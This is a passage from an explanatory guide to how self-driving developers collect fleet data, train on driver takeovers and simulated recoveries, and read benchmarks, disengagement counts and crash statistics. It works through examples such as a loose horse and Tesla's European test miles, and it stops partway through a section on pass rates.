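7. **Repeat the drive after a month of normal use.** Compare the number of warnings and the driver's hesitations with the first notes, and check whether the software has changed. One drive cannot show how trust grows, but a second may reveal that the driver has started to watch less.

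## How driving data are collected, and when they improve the system

A car will keep making the same mistake, however often the driver corrects it, until the developer changes the software. Recordings of such moments are an important source of data for that change. Companies often quote the total miles their cars have driven, but driving improves the system only if the car records something useful and the developer finds the recording, interprets it correctly and trains the system on it.

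### One rare event, from road to update

A loose horse runs across the road in front of a supervised car. The system does not slow down, so the driver brakes hard and just misses the horse.

The car cannot keep everything its cameras record. It holds the latest data briefly and then overwrites them, unless a trigger makes it save a clip. A trigger is a rule such as "save if the driver takes over" or "save if the car brakes hard". Here the driver's braking sets one off. If the horse had stopped at the roadside, neither rule would have applied and the car would have overwritten the recording.

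*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection system of this kind on production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. When a driver takes over, the system saves data from the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after. Each clip contains the sensor data, the path the software had planned and what the driver did instead.

The car then has to send the clip to the developer, but it may have no connection, or its storage may fill up first. A severe crash can also destroy the equipment that sends the data, so the worst crashes may be among the easiest to miss. A letter to NHTSA that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June cites Tesla's statement that poor connectivity and damaged communication systems can affect which events it captures.

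Next, a person or a program has to find the horse among thousands of other clips and label it. The label may identify the animal or give the path the car should have taken. If a program labels the horse as a shadow, the model learns to ignore it. Engineers can also turn the recorded images into a three-dimensional reconstruction of the road. A simulator can then show what the cameras would have seen if the car had braked earlier or been half a metre further left.

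One clip among millions has almost no effect when the engineers retrain the model, so they have to use it more often than other clips. This can make the model worse at something else. The new version therefore needs tests on ordinary roads as well as on the horse scene, because a car that now brakes for horses may also brake for a hedge moving in the wind.

Finally, the company releases the update, perhaps to a small group of cars first, and watches what happens. Even a large group may be too small to test whether the update helps cars respond correctly to horses, as the arithmetic below shows.

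### How often a fleet meets the event

Suppose a car meets a loose horse once every 10 million miles on average. A million customer cars that each drive 30 miles a day cover 30 million miles a day, so the fleet meets about three horses a day. A test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 100 miles a day covers 10,000 miles a day, so it meets about one horse every 1,000 days. The chance that it meets none in 1,000 days is about 37%.

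The customer fleet starts with a 3,000-fold advantage, but loses some of it at every step. The shares in this table are invented.

| Step | Share that gets through | Horses left per day |
|---|---|---|
| A car meets a horse | | 3 |
| A trigger saves the clip | 20% | 0.6 |
| The clip reaches the developer | 50% | 0.3 |
| The developer finds the horse in it | 50% | 0.15 |
| The clip is complete and the label is right | 80% | 0.12 |

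This leaves about 44 usable clips a year. A test fleet that records everything would get about one every three years, so the customer fleet still collects far more. It loses this advantage if only one event in 3,000 gets through all the steps. If its triggers never respond to a horse, it collects no clips of horses, however many miles it drives.

Looser triggers miss fewer events but produce more clips to send and check. If a trigger fires once every 1,000 miles, this fleet saves 30,000 clips a day, and 15,000 of them reach the developer. If a search program wrongly flags 1% of those, reviewers get 150 false alarms a day and a clip that actually shows a horse about once a week.

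The same arithmetic applies after the release. If 1% of the cars get the update first, they cover 300,000 miles a day and together encounter a loose horse about once every 33 days. A week of monitoring can reveal common new faults, such as needless braking, but the cars probably won't encounter a loose horse in that time.

### Customer cars, test cars and public datasets

| Source | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
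|---|---|---|
| Customer fleet | Vast mileage, many places, ordinary drivers | Often fewer sensors; only selected clips |
| Instrumented test fleet | Complete recordings, reference sensors, trained drivers | Few miles, in places the company chose |
| Public research dataset | Outsiders can inspect it and compare methods on it | Small and soon out of date |

Tesla says that owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and that its engineering fleet covered 793,000 miles with the system in eight European countries. If a car meets one horse every 10 million miles on average, the owners would have met about 650, while the engineers would have had an 8% chance of meeting one.

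Test cars make up for some of this with better measurements. Their lidar records the correct distance alongside the camera software's estimate, so nobody has to label the camera's errors by hand. A customer car with only cameras has no such reference, but some customer cars also have lidar. The Chinese production cars in the study by Ren and colleagues have seven cameras and one or two lidar units.

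Trained drivers also provide better examples to copy than ordinary owners, because a model that learns from owners may pick up their bad habits as well. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study of how driving models improve with scale, used only recordings of Waymo's safety drivers and left out every mile that the software drove.

Public datasets are much smaller. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists four popular ones, ranging from 15 hours (nuScenes) to 1,282 hours (nuPlan). At an average speed of 30 mph, nuPlan would have about one chance in 260 of containing the horse. Larger public datasets are planned. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) uses recordings from 28 countries, supplied by the company NATIX. The company has made 100 hours public and aims for an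 initial release of at least 2,000.

These sources work best together. A customer fleet can record an encounter with a horse, and a test team can then recreate it on a track with full sensors. A public dataset lets outsiders check whether a training method works on data that its inventors did not choose.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, software runs in a car without controlling it. While a person drives, the software computes what it would do, and the car saves a clip if that differs from what the driver does by more than a set amount. For example, the car saves a clip if the driver brakes for a horse and the software would have continued at 50 mph. Because a person is driving, shadow mode can collect data on roads where drivers prefer not to use the system. It also lets a developer try a new version before it controls any car.

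A disagreement between the driver and the software does not show which was right, since the driver may have braked to turn into a driveway. Disagreements are also common. If the software differs from the driver once every 50 miles, a million cars each driving 30 miles a day produce 600,000 disagreements a day. If neither the driver nor the software reacts to a hazard, there is no disagreement and the car saves no data.

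Shadow mode also hides errors that build up. Suppose the software would steer slightly too far left. The driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so a moment later the software starts again from a good position. If it had been in control, it would have had to recover from its own mistake.

### Driver takeovers as labels

When a driver takes over, the recording can serve as a training label without further annotation, because it indicates that something was wrong and shows what the driver did instead. But the label may be inaccurate, because the driver may have misjudged the situation or acted too late to show the right response.

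Of the takeovers that Ren and colleagues collected, 35.8% involved navigation, 33.5% lane changes and 22.3% avoiding obstacles. A driver who takes over because the car is about to miss a turning may not have prevented a crash, so the number of takeovers is a poor measure of how many dangerous mistakes the system makes.

If a driver brakes late for a pedestrian, a model that copies the recording learns to brake late too. Ren and colleagues tried to correct this in three steps:

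1. They made copies of the driver's correction that start between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier. At 15 m/s, a correction that starts two seconds earlier begins 30 metres sooner. They also made variations of the software's own plans, in case the driver had no need to intervene.
2. They trained a second model to score all these possible paths.
3. They replaced the recorded path with the best-scoring one, but only in the six seconds before the takeover and only if it scored clearly higher.

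After removing clips with missing or broken data, they had 11,162 takeovers to train on. They tested the software in 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The original version succeeded in 416 of them. Training it to copy the drivers raised this to 442, and training it on the corrected paths raised it to 479.

When another car cut in, direct copying lowered the software's success rate from 86.9% to 84.9%, whereas the corrected paths raised it to 92.7%. When the researchers replaced 78% of the recorded paths instead of 34%, the overall result was about two percentage points lower, so the drivers' actions were still worth keeping in most cases.

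The test was limited because it took place in simulation, where the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. Even the best version succeeded in only 51% of scenes in which it had to pass an obstacle while facing oncoming traffic.

### What former Tesla labellers describe

An investigation published in May by Reuters (2026) drew partly on interviews with nine former Tesla data labellers and a former Tesla self-driving engineer. Their accounts give a rare view of what happens to clips after they leave customers' cars.

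The labellers saw only the clips that managers assigned to them. One team in Palo Alto, nicknamed the "trauma team", reviewed near misses with pedestrians and had special permission to see the footage. Restricting access can protect the people in a recording, but it also meant most labellers could not know how common the worst failures were.

Public attention influenced what the labellers worked on. Four former employees said that managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts. One project followed a video in which sunlight reflected from a passenger's watch blinded a camera. Five said that clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and managers treated as a low priority. A fault may therefore remain even if the fleet records it often, because nobody has decided to fix it.

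Former employees also said that each update improved some behaviour and made other behaviour worse. Screens in the Utah office showed the miles between driver interventions, a figure that one former employee said "would go up and down like the stock market".

Tesla's labelling staff in Utah doubled to about 300 in the six months before the company launched its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025, and worked mainly on that launch. One former employee said Tesla limited the service area so that it could train the cars extensively on particular manoeuvres on particular streets. This is a reasonable way to prepare a local service, but it makes success on those streets weak evidence of how a customer's car will perform in another city.

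Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions, and Reuters did not see the videos. The labellers receive clips mostly when something has gone wrong, so their accounts cannot show how often the system fails. The accounts are more useful for understanding how Tesla organised the work, because several people described the same practices.

### Why more miles may add little

Most driving is repetitive. Naumann and colleagues found that NVIDIA's 8,192-hour dataset was 91.8% lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes. Another 1,000 hours of the same mixture would add only 52 hours of turns, most of them presumably uneventful.

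A model can do well on such data without learning to handle danger. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, point out that the rule "follow the car ahead at a safe distance" works in most recorded scenes but fails in the few dangerous ones. They examined the internal signals of several driving models and found that, before near-collisions, the models often registered the critical vehicle too late. Some models also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles from the scene, although this should have made driving easier. These models had apparently learned to use the surrounding traffic as a cue.

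Biased selection is harder to notice, because the total mileage can still look impressive. Tesla reports nearly 2 billion miles with its supervised system in 2025, of which just over 80 million, about 4%, were on local access roads. The company acknowledges that traffic, weather and lighting may influence when drivers switch the system on. If drivers switch it off whenever it snows, another billion miles will include very little driving in snow.

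A developer can instead collect more examples of the situations its data lack. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested this with data from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They chose two rare types of scenario that their model handled badly and added only hundreds or thousands of clips of them to the training data, while keeping the total at 2 million clips. Doubling the number of clips of these scenarios made the planned paths 9.7% to 16.9% more accurate, and quadrupling it made them 22.8% to 32.9% more accurate.

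The result is encouraging for large fleets with good triggers. But the hypothetical fleet above collects only 44 usable horse clips a year, so it would need more than a decade to reach 500. For the rarest events, developers have to make more use of each recording.

### How small errors compound

Many driving models learn by imitation, copying recorded human driving. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car half a metre off course. If the model drifts that far, it has to act in a situation it has rarely seen, and its next decision is likely to be worse. Researchers call this mismatch between the recordings and the situations the model encounters "covariate shift".

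To calculate how serious the problem can be, let T be the number of decisions on a trip and ε (epsilon) the probability of a mistake at each decision in familiar situations.

- If each mistake has no effect on later decisions, the expected number of mistakes is εT.
- In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car into unfamiliar situations and every later decision is wrong too. The first mistake comes, on average, about halfway through, so the expected number is roughly εT × T/2, or εT²/2.

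A model that makes 10 decisions a second makes 300 in half a minute. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the first formula gives 0.03 mistakes and the second gives 4.5. Over a full minute the first figure doubles to 0.06, while the second quadruples to 18. (The second formula is an approximation that works only while εT is small.)

Real cars usually do better than the worst case, because a model can often recover from a small drift. But the calculation explains why a model can match recorded driving almost perfectly and still leave the road when it drives by itself. More recordings of good driving reduce ε but do not teach the model how to get back on course.

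### Corrective data and simulation

In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The model drives, and an expert provides the correct action for each situation the model gets into. Engineers add these examples to the training data, retrain the model and repeat the process, so the model learns from situations its own mistakes create. If the expert can always show a way to recover, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the length of the drive instead of the square of the length.

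Letting a faulty model drift towards a kerb is dangerous on a real road, so developers mostly do it in simulation. comma.ai, which develops the openpilot software, trains its steering model this way. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes two simulators the company built from recordings of human driving. One shifts recorded images to show the road from a new position, and the other uses a learned model to generate the images. The simulator also supplies the correct action. The work covers steering and leaves speed control for later.

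Because openpilot is open source, outsiders can test what different kinds of data add to it. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends openpilot's model to follow a route and tests it in 433 reconstructed scenes. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres from the route. Otherwise it scores up to 1, depending on the car's progress.

| Version | Average score | Scenes failed by leaving the road or route | Scenes failed by hitting something ahead |
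|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot's original model | 0.377 | 132 | 38 |
| After training on human recordings | 0.766 | 56 | 15 |
| After adding corrective data | 0.907 | 16 | 15 |

The first improvement overstates the value of human recordings, because the original model could not take a route as input and openpilot does not turn at junctions. The second improvement is more informative. The researchers let the model drive in simulation, and whenever the car strayed from its lane, a program with access to the map calculated a path back. These corrections covered steering but did not include slowing down. Steering failures fell by more than two thirds, while front collisions stayed the same.

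By contrast, when the researchers added more imitation by having an earlier version directly copy the human drivers in the training scenes, its score fell by 0.071. They chose their final settings using the same 433 scenes, so 0.907 may somewhat overstate the system's performance, but their entry came third in a competition with hidden test scenes.

Developers can also create driving mistakes on purpose. *LaWanle* (2026) describes pushing a simulated car slightly off course near junctions and labelling 9,091 situations from the next 1.5 seconds with a way back on course. In one training run, these examples made up a quarter of every batch, which is one way to keep rare data from being lost among ordinary driving. In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) added simulated recoveries to real recordings and found that this improved three kinds of planning model.

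Engineers could use one good clip of the horse to create scenes in which the car arrives earlier, drives faster or starts closer to the kerb. Changing the horse's behaviour is harder, because many reconstructions replay the recorded movements of all other road users. Gao and colleagues found that a car that stopped correctly but set off late could be hit from behind by a recorded vehicle that did not react. A model trained in such scenes may learn to avoid the simulator's faults instead of real dangers.

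Continuous learning from driving is still uncommon in published research, though companies sometimes suggest that their fleets do it. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of methods for improving driving models after their initial training, concludes that most methods use driving feedback as a fixed dataset for a single round of improvement.

### What scaling studies have measured

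Several companies and universities have trained the same kind of model on increasing amounts of data. They measured how closely it matched recorded driving, how well it drove in simulation, or both.

| Study | Training data | Match with recorded driving | Driving in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues (Waymo) | 447,000 hours, 5.6 million miles | Improved steadily | Failures fell steadily |
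| Naumann and colleagues (NVIDIA) | 16 to 8,192 hours | Improved throughout, but by only 2.6% in the last doubling | No improvement after 256 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues (Li Auto) | 10,000 to 4 million clips, up to 30,000 hours | Error fell by about 12% with each doubling | Navigation kept improving; gains in safety slowed after 200,000 to 700,000 clips |
| Jeon and colleagues | Tens of thousands of nine-second scenes | Not compared here | Little improvement from imitation after about 20,000 scenes |

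Waymo's study is the best evidence that scale can improve the driving itself. But Baniodeh and colleagues increased model size and computing power along with the data, so the improvement does not come from data alone. They found that with ten times the computing power, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples.

A simulated drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Fewer failures therefore do not necessarily mean proportionally fewer crashes.

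The same study tested whether a model can learn from recordings of other road users. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles driven by Waymo's staff. This suggests that every car a fleet passes can provide useful data. However, all the observations came from sensors on Waymo's vehicles, and recordings from cheaper cameras might be less useful.

NVIDIA's results are less encouraging. In two simulated motorway scenarios, the average distance before the car left the road stopped improving at around 1 km. Naumann and colleagues blame this partly on covariate shift. They also calculated that their model would need about 4,000 more hours of data to predict the car's position three seconds ahead 1% more accurately, about 29,000 for 3% and about 273,000 for 5%.

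A million customer cars that each drive an hour a day would produce 273,000 hours of driving in less than seven hours, so a company with that many cars would have no shortage of ordinary driving data. Using a larger model may also reduce the amount of data needed. A model with a bigger image-processing network matched the smaller model's best result with about 3,000 hours of driving instead of 8,192.

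Several differences could explain why Waymo found steady gains and the others found a plateau. Waymo's dataset was about 55 times as large as NVIDIA's. Waymo's model received a list of objects and their positions, whereas NVIDIA's model had to interpret camera images, and simulated images may have caused it to make errors. No study has tested these explanations against each other.

Jeon and colleagues also compare imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error in simulation. A model trained this way on no more than 10,000 scenes collided far less often than imitation models trained on many more. The simulation left out traffic lights, so the result does not apply directly to city driving, but it supports the view that practice in simulation can improve a model in ways that more recordings cannot.

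### Consent and privacy

An owner can agree to share data from the car, but the pedestrians and other drivers recorded by its cameras have not given their consent. In the European Union, a recording that identifies someone is personal data, so a company needs a legal basis to collect and use it. Footage from cameras that watch the driver is even more sensitive.

These limits affect both the quantity and the quality of the data. If 30% of owners refuse to share clips, the cars that are allowed to upload them still encounter 2.1 horses a day. This loss matters little if the owners who refuse drive in the same places as everyone else. If a country forbids uploads, its road signs and local habits disappear from the data, and a larger fleet elsewhere cannot replace them.

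Developers can blur faces and licence plates, as in the 28-country dataset. This protects people's privacy but removes a little useful information, since a face can show whether a pedestrian has seen the car. Recording only short clips with strict triggers also intrudes less than recording continuously, but developers are then less likely to discover events they did not think to look for.

### Questions to ask about "billions of miles of data"

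Tesla's 6.5 billion miles are miles that owners drove with the system on. The figure does not reveal how much of that driving Tesla recorded, uploaded or used for training. For this or any similar claim, ask:

- **Who was driving?** Miles driven by the system, by hand with shadow mode, and by trained test drivers provide different information.
- **How many hours did the company keep and train on?** The answer may be a tiny fraction of the miles driven.
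- **What makes a car save a clip?** Ask for an example of a dangerous event that the triggers would miss.
- **How does the company check its labels?** Lidar measurements or a second reviewer are better than a takeover accepted without question.
- **How much of the data covers the situation in question?** A million motorway miles may contain no unprotected left turns.
- **Do the data include recoveries from the system's own mistakes?** If not, more miles may leave the compounding errors in place.
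- **What improved after the last update, and what became worse?** A company that follows its data through to the road should be able to answer both.
- **How many miles did the new version drive before the company called it a success?** Compare this with how often the event happens.

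## How to read benchmarks, simulations and road tests

A new system, or a new version of an old one, may drive for months before it has had enough crashes to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Until then, developers and regulators rely on benchmarks, simulations and road tests with a safety driver. These can reveal faults early, but each supports a much narrower claim than "this car is safe".

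### Why a close match with recorded driving can mean little

In an open-loop test, the software receives recorded sensor data and plans a path for the next few seconds. A program measures how far this path lies from the one the human driver took, usually as an average distance in metres. The plan has no effect on what happens next, because the recording continues unchanged. In a closed-loop test, the software controls the car, usually in a simulator, so its actions affect the situations it has to handle next.

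Suppose two models plan paths for 1,000 recorded scenes. Model A's path is 0.3 metres from the human driver's in 999 of them. In the last scene, the human stopped for a pedestrian, but Model A drives on, hits the pedestrian and ends up 10 metres from the human's position. Model B is 0.6 metres off in every scene and hits nobody. Model A still has about half the average error, at 0.31 metres compared with 0.6 for Model B.

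The measure also penalises good driving that differs from the recording. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran two expert driving programs on the same simulated route, and they braked at clearly different points. A model that copied one would show a large error when measured against the other.

Open-loop tests also don't show how small errors compound once a model drives by itself, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* treats their scores as auxiliary evidence.

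*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven models. The driving score combines how much of a simulated route the car completes with penalties for its mistakes.

| Model | Error against recorded driving | Driving score (out of 100) | Routes completed without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 37.72 | 9.5% |
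| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 m | 52.80 | 30.7% |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 39.42 | 10.0% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 m | 65.89 | 48.2% |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 m | 39.88 | 28.1% |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 42.91 | 30.7% |
| TCP | 1.70 m | 23.63 | 7.7% |

UniAD has the lowest error and the second-worst driving score. The rank correlation between error and driving score is −0.36, where −1 would mean that a lower error always went with better driving. With only seven models, this correlation could easily be due to chance, but the sample is also too small to rule out a relationship.

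A very large error may still be a bad sign. TCP has by far the largest error and drives worst. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five models on more varied driving and also found that the model with the largest error drove worst, although the better models ranked differently in the two kinds of test.

Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a simple network matched the best open-loop results on the nuScenes dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road. In most recordings the car keeps moving much as it was, so a network can get a low error by predicting that it will.

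### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

NAVSIM is a compromise between the two kinds of test. It uses recorded scenes from real roads. The model plans a path once, and a program moves the car along it for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The program then scores the path by its consequences:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 · progress + 5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort) / 12

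Each item is scored from 0 to 1. A car that makes 80% of the possible progress and does everything else perfectly scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92, which the tables show as 92. A car that causes a collision usually scores 0, even if the ride was smooth.

The standard test has 12,146 scenes, according to *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026). The recorded human drivers score 94.8 on it, and a model in *EponaX* (2026) reaches 92.5. In September, the carmaker Xiaomi reported 95.3 in *DriveZero* (2026) and said this surpassed the human driver.

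In *EponaX*, the human drivers scored 100 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision, and 99.9 for comfort. Almost all the points they lost were for progress, where they scored 87.5. A model can therefore beat them only by getting further in four seconds, which is not evidence of safer driving.

The same Xiaomi model scored 57.1 on NAVSIM's harder test, which has 450 original scenes and 5,462 continuations that show whether a model can recover from a changed position. It scored 46.6 on HUGSIM, where the car can leave the recorded path. The tests use different scoring formulas, so the size of the drop means little, but both scores leave far more room for improvement than 95.3 does.

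Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop. It has 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, covering 44 kinds of difficult situation. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each mistake: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

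Wang and colleagues' table of 15 models, with results up to spring 2026, shows a best driving score of 89.15 and a best success rate of 71.4%. Even the model with the highest success rate made a mistake or failed to finish on more than a quarter of the routes. The routes are deliberately difficult, so this failure rate does not predict how often a car would fail on an ordinary trip.

NAVSIM scores predict Bench2Drive results much better than the average error does, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models. One exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision score of the eight and came third on NAVSIM but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. Anyone comparing two scores should also check that they use the same rules, since Hydra-NeXt gets 65.89 or 73.86 depending on how slow driving is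 scored.

The benchmark itself can be faulty. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examines Bench2Drive's default controller, which converts a model's planned path into steering. In some scenarios, the controller overrode the model's steering in more than half the frames and steered towards the next point on the route instead. When the researchers switched off this override and repeated a common ten-route test, UniAD's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's hardly changed.

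Another program in the test ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the next route point. It scored 48.57 and completed two of the ten routes without a fault, while the well-known models each completed three. Ten routes are too few for a precise ranking, but a score close to this program's is poor evidence that a model can detect what is around it.

Bench2Drive's comfort score was also flawed because it rewarded cars for standing still. Across eight models, the score had a 0.97 correlation with the time the car spent stationary.

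### How engineers create test scenarios

Simulation lets engineers repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without risk. According to Zhou and colleagues, these situations come from expert knowledge, traffic rules, recorded driving, accident reports and, increasingly, generative AI.

Engineers usually start with a description of a situation, such as "a car cuts in on a motorway". They then set ranges, perhaps a gap of 10 to 50 metres and a speed difference of up to 10 m/s, and choose exact values for each test. Six quantities with ten values each give a million tests. At 20 seconds per test, one simulator running in real time would need about 230 days to run them all.

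Most of those tests would be uneventful, so researchers search for the dangerous ones. One method, subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. Engineers simulate ordinary traffic, keep the most dangerous 10% of cases, create variations of them, and repeat. After six rounds of 1,000 simulations each, or 6,000 in total, they reach events with a probability of about one in a million. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well they modeled ordinary traffic at the start.

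### The gap between simulation and reality

A simulated test can mislead by missing failures that would occur in reality, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call "false confidence", or by producing failures that would not occur in reality, which they call "false alarms".

The direct way to measure the gap between a simulator and a test track is to run the same scenarios on both. Suppose a car fails 10 of 100 scenarios on the track and 11 in the simulator, with 6 failures in common. The results agree on 91 of the 100 scenarios, but the simulator missed 4 of the 10 real failures, and 5 of its 11 failures were false. A company that reports only the 91% agreement omits these errors, which are the most important part of the result.

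In a 2025 experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues looked for the cause of such differences. They ran hundreds of tests with a small indoor car, which had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles, and compared four set-ups:

- **Pure simulation:** both the car and its surroundings are virtual.
- **Vehicle-in-the-loop:** the real car moves, but its software receives simulated images.
- **Mixed reality:** the real car uses its own sensors, and the researchers insert virtual objects into the data.
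- **Real driving:** everything is physical.

Pure simulation showed too little of the variation in real driving. Putting the real car in the loop made its movements more realistic, but the images were still artificial. Mixed reality came closest to real driving. Differences in sensing affected the car's behaviour more than differences in how it moved. The car was a scale model on tracks a few metres across, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a full-size car at motorway speed. The experiment is still a reason to ask how a company simulates its sensors, as well as whether its virtual car brakes correctly.

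Researchers often measure only part of the gap between simulation and real roads. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed in 2026, only 61 used more than one family of measures, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes. A study may show that its simulated images look more realistic without showing that the car then passes and fails the same tests in simulation as on the road.

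### What engineers at a carmaker found usable

For *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues presented 17 academic testing studies to 21 practitioners at a long-established carmaker. The carmaker is unnamed, but two of the four authors work at Volvo Cars. The practitioners judged most of the methods relevant, and some resembled their own work.

| Method | The practitioners' view |
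|---|---|
| Calculate the hardest situation the car could still handle | Highly valuable, because versions differ most near the safety limit |
| Subset simulation | Similar techniques already in use, but real scenarios have too many variables |
| Clothing patterns that confuse the software | Highly relevant, because clothing colours had caused similar problems in practice |
| Evolve scenarios until the car breaks a traffic rule | Promising, but the company could not freely modify many of its recorded scenarios |
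| Change individual pixels in camera images | Doubtful, because a real camera might never record such an image |

Calculating the stopping distance first avoids wasted tests. A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 14 metres to stop. If it brakes without delay, it cannot stop before reaching a pedestrian 10 metres ahead but can easily stop for one 50 metres ahead. The informative tests place the pedestrian just beyond 14 metres plus the distance the car covers before it reacts.

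The practitioners objected mainly to unrealistic scenarios and to methods that need several complicated tools. They gave their opinions in a workshop and did not try all the methods, so the study is evidence of what one company would consider using. Only one of the 17 studies deals with how to show that testing is complete, while the other 16 look for dangerous scenarios. The practitioners still had no agreed target for how much testing is enough.

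### Why disengagement counts mislead

In tests on public roads, the figure that attracts the most attention is miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the human or the system ends automated control for any reason. Four things can change the figure even if the software stays the same.

The number of disengagements depends on the route. A car may have one in 10,000 miles on a quiet motorway and fifty over the same distance in a city centre.

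The number of disengagements in a road test depends partly on how cautious the safety driver is. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake in 1,000 miles. A cautious driver who takes over for that mistake, and nine other times when the car would have coped, reports ten disengagements. A driver who takes over only for the mistake reports one. If a company treats the count as a score, its drivers have a reason to wait longer before taking over, which makes the test more dangerous and the result look better.

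For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each disengagement that followed a technical failure or that the company judged necessary for safety. The rule did not cover supervised systems such as Tesla's, because they are Level 2. The regulations that the California DMV adopted in 2026 emphasise more specific events: system failures that affect the driving task, immobilised cars, and hard braking. Older and newer Californian figures are therefore not a continuous series.

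A driver may take over to avoid hitting a child, to correct a missed turning or to take a lunch break. Only the first concerns safety directly. A useful report gives the reason for each disengagement and, where safety was at stake, an estimate of what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. That estimate usually comes from a simulator, so it has the weaknesses described above.

The count is most useful within one company, if the routes, drivers and rules stay the same from one software version to the next.

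### The rule of three

The crash rate can be above zero even if a test records no crashes. A simple rule gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with that result.

Suppose crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). To find the rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely, set

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

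At any higher rate, a clean record would be even less likely. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

| Driving without the event | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| One 30-mile test drive | 1 per 10 miles |
| Tesla's test miles in Finland, 40,064 | 75 per million miles |
| Tesla's European test miles, 793,000 | 3.8 per million miles |
| 275 million miles | 1.09 per 100 million miles |

The rule works only if the event would have been recorded had it happened. Tesla's filing for European approval lists no minor collisions in 70 million motorway miles by its older American cars, with an upper bound of 0.053 per million miles. But the filing also says that these cars do not log minor collisions, so neither the zero nor the upper bound shows how often such collisions happen.

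### Tesla's European test miles

The summary of Tesla's filing reports 793,000 miles driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in eight European countries without a collision "due to FSD performance". A later section gives 993,940 miles for all the European countries tested, which lowers the upper bound on the rate of such collisions from 3.8 to 3.0 per million miles. Both bounds are a little below the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles that IIHS found for human drivers in four US cities.

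It would be wrong to conclude that the system has beaten human drivers, because the two counts differ in several ways:

- Tesla leaves out collisions that it does not attribute to the system. The human figure includes crashes whoever was to blame.
- Tesla counts a collision if an airbag or similar restraint deploys or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The police also record gentler collisions.
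- More than half of Tesla's miles were on motorways, and all of them were in Europe.
- A trained safety driver was ready to prevent a collision throughout.

For a closer comparison, Tesla's filing gives collision rates by road type for European customers who drove newer Teslas by hand. At those rates, customers covering the same 993,940 miles would be expected to have about one collision, with a 35% chance of none. Tesla's trained operators also drove almost 2 million miles by hand in Europe to collect training data, and the filing lists no collisions for them either. The lack of collisions is good news, but careful drivers and modest mileage are enough to explain it.

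### Why deaths need hundreds of millions of miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same calculation to deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

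Even a system twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A system exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance. A fleet that does have a death needs more miles to support the same claim.

Miles driven with an old software version are only indirect evidence about a new one. Zhou and colleagues credit the RAND result with helping to move the field towards scenario-based testing. Scenario tests can find faults much sooner than road driving, but they do not measure the death rate.

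### What a 99% pass rate means on a trip

Tesla also tested its system on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome between June and November 2025. The filing reports more than 230,000 tests, an overall pass rate above 99% and no "safety-critical events". Each test is one encounter with a feature such as a junction, crossing or traffic light. The system fails a test if the safety driver has to take over to keep the car safe or legal.

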